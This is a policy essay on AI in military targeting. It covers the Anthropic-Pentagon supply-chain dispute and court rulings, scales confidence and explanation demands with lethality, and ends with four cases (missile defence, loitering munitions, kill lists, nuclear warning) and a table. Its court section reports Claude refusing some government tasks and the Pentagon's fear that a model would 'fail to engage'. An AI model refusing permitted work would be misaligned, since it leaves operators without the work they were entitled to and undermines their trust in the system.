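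American officials point to the chain of command. "AI is not making lethal decisions," Hegseth told senators, according to Lyngaas. The argument is that if a commander answers for every strike, no separate rule has to require explanations from the software. But commanders can properly answer for a strike only if they have enough information to judge the software. Corn, the former military lawyer, told Lyngaas that people need "a confidence level" that an autonomous system will stay within the law. He did not mean a score displayed by the system, and none of these rules specifies how to establish such confidence.

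Officials also argue that war is too fast and adversaries too capable for civilian procedures. The targeting doctrine suggests that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that rules can go out of date within six months and must take account of what adversaries are doing. This is a good argument against asking an officer to read a long explanation while a missile approaches, but not against having testers publish an error rate for civilian trucks beforehand or having the software save a log.

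### Anthropic's conditions

A supplier can also set conditions. Anthropic, the American company behind Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two later disagreed over terms. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful uses", while Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

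Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that the military must make operational decisions and said that his exceptions concerned broad areas of use, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

The claim is plausible, given how language models handle confidence and how poorly image systems can perform in new conditions. But Anthropic based its condition on a general judgement and published no error rate at which it would have lifted the condition. The condition also did not cover decision support, although an officer who trusts a wrong recommendation from Claude can kill as many people as an autonomous weapon can.

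The Pentagon replied that it had a different worry about reliability, which was that the model might refuse to work. In March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, allowing the government to keep the company's products out of defence work. The appeals court later accepted his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (quoted in Military Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

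Hegseth's concern is also reasonable, because an officer who depends on software to warn of an incoming missile needs to know that it won't refuse. Anthropic feared that a model would identify the wrong target, while the Pentagon feared that it would do nothing. A contract could address both failures by listing the permitted uses, requiring tests for wrong targets and unexpected refusals, and stating what results would permit a new use. The "any lawful use" rule settles who decides but doesn't require either test.

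The courts have disagreed about the designation. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic under one of the laws. She found that the government had retaliated for the company's public criticism rather than acted because of a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

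Restrictions that Anthropic had trained into Claude had stopped it from performing some tasks for government users, so the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system would "fail to engage". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had since resolved those refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply altered updates. By that reasoning, almost any company that trains and updates a model for the military has the means to interfere with it, though Anthropic stood out because it was willing to enforce limits.

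Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law to address threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that contractors would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being named a threat to national security.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to grant the request because it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018. Unless the court agrees to rehear the case, other suppliers who think their models aren't ready to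 choose targets will have to weigh saying so in a contract against the risk of the same designation.

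## Whether the demands should rise with lethality

American rules often require less of software that advises an officer than of a weapon that fires by itself, on the assumption that the officer will catch the software's mistakes. Another possible principle is that the more lethal a system is, the more its users should know about how certain its output is and what produced it. Whether that principle is right depends partly on what "more lethal" means.

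### What makes one system more lethal than another

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, distinguishes direct involvement in lethal force from how much authority people give a machine. Software that drives a supply lorry by itself may rarely kill anyone, while a program that only suggests names for a target list may contribute to thousands of deaths.

Lethality also depends on how likely an error is to kill, how many people would die, whether anyone could stop the act in time, and how many decisions the system takes part in. A planner can combine these in a rough estimate:

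wrongful deaths per year = decisions × error rate × share of errors nobody stops × deaths per error

A program that most people would call less lethal can cause more wrongful deaths. Suppose one program chooses targets for large missiles. It handles ten strikes a year and errs once in 1,000 strikes. Nobody can stop a missile in flight, and each error kills 50 civilians, so the program causes an average of 0.5 wrongful deaths a year. Another program, which most people would call less lethal, proposes 1,000 names a year for attack, and one in ten of them is wrong. Officers catch half of these errors, and each of the others kills one person. This program causes an average of 50 wrongful deaths a year, a hundred times as many.

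The missile program would make an error about once a century, so its users would probably never learn from experience what its errors look like. The list program would make about two errors a week, and an army that checked for them could study them. When errors are very rare and very deadly, people need evidence other than the record of use.

The number of decisions can grow quickly. According to the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Israeli officials credited an AI system called Habsora with greatly increasing the number of sites in Gaza that the military could target, which had been 50 a year. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, put the new figure at 100 a day. At that rate, a 1 per cent error rate would produce an average of one wrong target a day.

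Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, ask people who discuss these systems to specify whether a system advises, recommends or executes. The more a machine decides alone, the larger the share of errors that nobody stops. MIL-STD-882E therefore requires less work when a person has to complete the command. But *Beyond Killer Robots* points out that time pressure can make human oversight a formality. If an officer spends 20 seconds on each recommendation, assessors should treat the software more like a system that executes.

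### The argument for rising demands

The case for the principle has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The graver and less reversible a harm is, the stronger the justification a person needs for risking it.
2. To justify the risk, the person must know how likely an error is and have reasons for acting.
3. When the person relies on software, tests of its confidence supply the likelihood and explanations of its output supply the reasons.
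4. So the graver the harm, the better both the confidence evidence and the explanations must be.

The first premise is easy to accept, because nobody can undo the farmer's death, whereas a court can release a wrongly jailed prisoner and pay compensation. But the threshold formula also requires weighing the harm of a wrong strike against the harm of holding fire.

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz et al., 2017) gives some support to raising the demands with lethality. It finds that society expects people to explain a decision when it affects someone else, when there is value in knowing whether it was wrong, and when there is some reason to suspect an error. It suggests that people may ask for an explanation on weaker evidence of error when the injury is serious and someone can clearly put it right. It also stresses that explanations take time. Hospitals make new doctors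 explain their decisions to senior colleagues but don't require this of experienced doctors, who make fewer mistakes and whose time is worth more.

They also describe an exception that challenges the second premise. Under American product liability law, a person injured by a badly designed product can recover damages without anyone examining how the manufacturer made its design decisions. But compensation doesn't justify a strike, so the exception doesn't undermine the premise for people deciding whether to fire.

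The third premise treats the officer's reason for striking and the cause of the model's label as the same thing. The officer might strike because the truck carries a launcher that is about to fire, while the model might have labelled the truck by the shape of its rear axle. If a unit beside the road can see the launcher, the officer has a good reason to strike without knowing anything about the model. An officer with a perfectly faithful heat map and no other evidence is still relying entirely on the software. The argument therefore supports demanding better evidence about confidence and better reasons as the harm gets graver, but those reasons need not always come from an explanation of the model.

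### Wood on trust without transparency

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that people can reasonably trust a system whose workings nobody can see. People also trust one another without seeing into each other's minds. Wood builds on research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman that divides trust into judgements about whether someone is capable, reliable, sincere and ethical. He thinks users could call an opaque weapon capable, reliable and, with some awkwardness, ethical if it worked as intended in a huge range of tests and held back whenever targets were unclear or an attack would probably kill many civilians.

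If some of a system's explanations are wrong or misleading, users may trust it less than if it had never offered any. A system that gives no explanations may also remind users to judge for themselves. Wood says this is an argument against expecting explainable AI to solve the problem of trust, not against explainable AI itself.

He compares the user of such a system to a dog handler, who can't explain everything the dog does but knows from long familiarity when it may misbehave, and is responsible for letting it off the leash. The comparison rightly holds the user responsible, but an officer would struggle to gain that familiarity. A handler sees what the dog does and can correct it, whereas the officer may never learn what the last truck was carrying. Months of use could therefore make the officer confident in the system without knowing how often it is wrong. An update can also replace the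 model overnight, and what the officer had learned about the old one may no longer apply.

Wood's example of a well-tested weapon is a fair challenge to the view that explanation is always necessary. If a weapon works in every condition it will meet, an explanation adds little to the case for using it. But Wood assumes test evidence that is very hard to get for rare fatal errors, which are the errors tests are most likely to miss. His argument still requires evidence that justifies confidence in the weapon, and it makes the need for explanation depend on how much the tests leave uncovered.

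The Lieber Institute article takes the other side and argues that militaries should give explainability higher priority.

### London on accuracy before explanation

The philosopher Alex John London made a related argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed this was false.

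London concludes that when people understand causes poorly, testing whether something works matters more than explaining how. Because less accurate tools lead to more deaths, he calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless those models bring patients some offsetting benefit. He still wants regulators to limit each opaque system to specific tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, testers to compare it with current practice, and hospitals to keep checking it in use.

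The truck example shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose an opaque model mislabels one ordinary truck in 10,000 and a readable model mislabels two. Over 100,000 ordinary trucks, the opaque model raises 10 false alerts and the readable one raises 20. A commander who prefers the readable model on safety grounds would need evidence that reading its rules helps officers reject at least 10 more false alerts. The commander can't assume this, because people in the experiments on explanations often failed to reject wrong advice. Rudin replies that readable models are usually about as accurate as opaque ones, so commanders should seldom face this choice.

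A better reply to London is that such evidence is much harder to get in war than in a drug trial, where researchers can follow every patient and no enemy is trying to spoil the results. London's argument supports using an opaque system only if someone has tested it on its intended task, in the conditions where it will be used, which is a demanding standard for a weapon.

A patient can also refuse a drug, and stands to benefit from taking it, whereas the farmer has no choice and gets no benefit. This is a strong reason to protect him from errors, but not a reason to choose a readable model that would kill more farmers.

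Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) argue in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that designers have another reason to build interpretable systems, which is that clinicians may prefer them to more accurate black boxes. A more accurate tool doesn't help patients if doctors won't use it. This argument is weaker for targeting, where the greater danger is that officers will accept the software's output too readily.

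In a 2025 review of the medical debate, Blackman finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling but doesn't extend it to all medical AI that lacks explanations. The same distinction makes sense for weapons. An officer who makes the decision may know something that isn't in the software's data, such as that local farmers are laying irrigation pipes this week. An autonomous weapon can't use that knowledge unless someone has built it into the weapon's limits beforehand.

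### Whether machines face a double standard

Soldiers often explain their decisions badly too. A soldier may fire because something "felt wrong" and work out the reasons later. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are.

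In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill divides the double standard argument into two premises, that opaque AI is at least as transparent as a human decision-maker and that, if so, it is a mistake to ask for more transparency from AI. He disputes the second premise. He argues that people can accept human opacity because the hidden processes in human minds are fairly stable, similar from person to person and safe. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue different goals, so their hidden processes may produce new kinds of error.

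Hill's argument works better if it is about familiarity rather than safety, because soldiers have massacred civilians out of anger, fear and revenge. Armies have long experience of what frightened and exhausted people do, and they use training, rest, supervision and courts to limit the damage. None of these prepares anyone for a model that treats a dirt road as a sign of a missile launcher. A thousand drones running the same model may also all make the same mistake at about the same time, whereas a thousand officers will make a variety of mistakes.

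A model is also easier to examine than a soldier. An investigator can test it on a thousand versions of the same picture, changing only the road. Nobody can do that with a soldier, who would get tired and has a right to privacy. A higher standard for machines can therefore be fair simply because it is easier to meet.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommended in 2017 that AI should, for now, meet a standard of explanation similar to the one for people, but they left open a different standard in future. They noted that some explanations are easy for people and hard for AI systems, while others are easy for AI systems and hard for people. For a strike on a truck, a similar standard would at least require the officer to say why the truck was a lawful target. Replacing a lookout with software shouldn't lower that requirement.

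### When there is no time to explain

A ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile. If more dangerous decisions require more explanation, the crew would have more to read when they have little time. This is a good objection to showing explanations at the moment of decision, but it doesn't apply to examining the system months before or reconstructing events in the months afterwards.

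Wood (2026) argues in *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems* that people can control a weapon by setting its targets and the limits on its use before they launch it. He gives the example of an office thermostat that he sets in the morning and can't change later. A colleague whose illness makes cold rooms dangerous then comes to a meeting. The thermostat can't adjust for the illness, but Wood still controls it, and he is the one who failed to plan for the visit.

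The example supports holding commanders responsible, but it also shows that they can't foresee every change after they set a weapon's limits. If a commander allows a weapon to attack trucks in a valley from noon to two, a convoy of refugees may still arrive at one o'clock. The limits therefore need to be tighter when conditions can change quickly and nobody can call the weapon back.

A force's own choices can also create time pressure. The officer has two minutes because of where the drone is, how many alerts the commander expects each officer to handle and how soon the launcher might fire. The enemy controls only the last of these. A lack of time doesn't improve the evidence, so if a force can neither test a system adequately beforehand nor check its output in time, the system may be unfit for that use.

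### Killing for reasons that no one can state

Some critics would object even to a perfectly tested system, because they hold that nobody may kill a person for reasons that no one can state. They often express this as a requirement of human dignity. Johnson and Axinn argue in *The Morality of Autonomous Robots* (2013) that letting a programmed machine "decide" to kill a person abandons the idea of dignity. Human Rights Watch objects that such machines would kill without being able to understand or respect the value of a life. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015) that a machine can't act for the right reasons even if it does what a good soldier would do.

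*Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* recommends that campaigners rely on dignity rather than on the claim that machines can't tell civilians from combatants. Better engineering might make that claim false, and the claim also implies that killing combatants by machine is acceptable as long as civilians are safe.

But the appeal to dignity may also count against weapons the law permits, such as artillery, because a shell doesn't recognise anyone's humanity either. Defense One (2015) points out that few soldiers think about an enemy's moral worth each time they pull a trigger, and that some act out of hatred. A soldier could still act for good reasons, whereas a machine can't act for reasons at all. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics have had difficulty explaining why this should make a large moral difference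 to the combatant who dies.

A weaker version of the claim avoids the problem with artillery. It requires only that someone be able to say, before the attack, why the target is lawful. The commander of a gun battery can usually do that, for example by saying that enemy mortars are firing from a particular wood. An officer who can say only that a man scored 87 out of 100 does not meet the requirement.

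Charles Nesson, a law professor, gave an example in 1979 that helps show why the score isn't enough. Of 25 prisoners in a yard, 24 join in killing a guard and one hides. Nobody can tell which one hid. Each prisoner is 96 per cent likely to be guilty, but most people think it would be wrong to convict any of them on that figure alone, because none of the evidence is about him in particular.

The comparison with punishment is weak for uniformed soldiers, who are lawful targets because of their role, whatever they have done. It is much stronger for people in ordinary clothes whom software selects because they resemble suspected militants. People who judge only by results may still prefer the software's score if it leads to fewer wrongful deaths than officers' reasons do. Nobody has published evidence that any such system does so, and until someone does, people who take this view have little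 basis for giving up officers' reasons.

This version of the claim requires evidence about the target that a person can state and check, even if the model becomes more accurate. It doesn't require an explanation of how the model works internally.

### Four cases

**Defence against incoming missiles.** Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, told ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s. These weapons have to act quickly and usually target objects. The main danger is to friendly or civilian aircraft, as the Patriot shootings showed. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 flights in the 2003 war. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system would attack fewer than one friendly flight in 41,000, testers would need about 123,000 independent flights without an error. They could replay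 recorded radar tracks but would have to add cases in which an aircraft's identification equipment fails. Explanation matters most at approval, when engineers can still narrow an overly broad definition of a threat.

A **loitering munition** is a drone that circles over an area, picks out a vehicle and dives into it. This case resembles the truck case, except that no officer is involved. A heat map would be useless during the attack because nobody would be there to read it, so testers have to find out beforehand whether the model relies on dirt roads. The commander's knowledge of the area also becomes more outdated the longer the drone circles. If ordinary trucks use the road, or the testers never tried the model in these conditions, that use should be prohibited.

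**A ranked list of named people.** Software that produces such a list only recommends, so it is the least autonomous of the three systems that select targets. It may still lead to the most deaths, because the list is long and attacks also kill relatives of the people named. Staff usually have time to check the list, since they can compile and review it over weeks. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) examines how and why a person becomes the object of an attack, and discusses "signature strikes", in which drones attacked groups of men because they showed certain characteristics. Ranking people by how closely they match a set of characteristics raises the same concern for each name on the list. Analysts could use the list to decide whom to investigate, but states should prohibit attacks based on the score alone and require an officer to write down the other evidence for each name.

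A machine used in nuclear launch decisions would only advise, perhaps once in a lifetime, but an error could kill millions. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, later told the BBC that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". He judged it a false alarm, partly because he doubted that a real attack would begin with only five missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently triggered the alert.

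No one can calibrate a system on real nuclear attacks, because there haven't been any between nuclear powers. Suppose a system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm every ten years, and the chance of a surprise attack in any year is 1 in 1,000. Over 1,000 years there would be about 100 false alarms and one real attack, so about 99 per cent of alarms would be false. To show that false alarms happen less than once a century, testers would need about 300 years without one.

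In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control that decision. Neither commitment clearly rules out software that recommends a launch, and a president with only minutes to decide might find it hard to reject one. An explanation from the software wouldn't solve this, because written reasoning can be persuasive without accurately describing how the software reached its recommendation.

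States should therefore prohibit AI from recommending a launch. They could still let it look for signs that an alarm is false, such as sunlight at a certain angle. An enemy might try to exploit software that encourages doubt, but a country whose submarines would survive a first strike can wait longer.

Table entries that name a person, body or document are adapted from a published rule or proposal. The others follow from the arguments above. "Prohibit" marks uses for which no amount of the confidence evidence or explanation now available seems enough.

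| Case | At approval | Before the mission | At the decision | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence: confidence | Rate of false engagements on recorded friendly and civilian flights | Amount of friendly traffic; a check of identification equipment | A warning if the track is unlike those in the tests | A count of false alarms, compared with the number of flights |
| Missile defence: explanation | The criteria for each threat label | Which local aircraft could meet those criteria | Clear system status, as the Pentagon's directive requires | Radar tracks, labels and crew actions, in the logs Utrecht University proposed |
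| Loitering munition: confidence | Error rates for each condition, with use limited to tested tasks, as London proposes for medicine | An estimate of civilian traffic. Prohibit use in untested conditions | Automatic abstention if the image is unfamiliar | A check of what the weapon hit, where possible |
| Loitering munition: explanation | Tests of which features the model relies on | What triggers an attack, which the ICRC says commanders should understand | None, because nobody is there to read it | The last images and scores, sent before impact |
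| List of named people: confidence | Accuracy at each rating level in identifying lawful targets | The age and origin of the data on each person | Prohibit attacks based on the score alone | A comparison of the list with facts established later |
| List of named people: explanation | A readable model if one is equally accurate, as Rudin proposes | Written evidence for each name, apart from the score | An officer's stated reason for this attack | The software's role, which Amnesty's Amanda Klasing wants in reports to Congress |
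| Nuclear launch advice: confidence | Prohibit recommendations to launch, which nobody can test adequately | Tests of whether different warning sensors fail together | Confirmation from an independent kind of sensor | A study of every false alarm |
| Nuclear launch advice: explanation | A public rule on what AI may show to leaders | Exercises that include convincing false alarms | The source of the alarm and reasons to doubt it, with humans in the loop, as the 2022 US review promised | A full record for independent reviewers |
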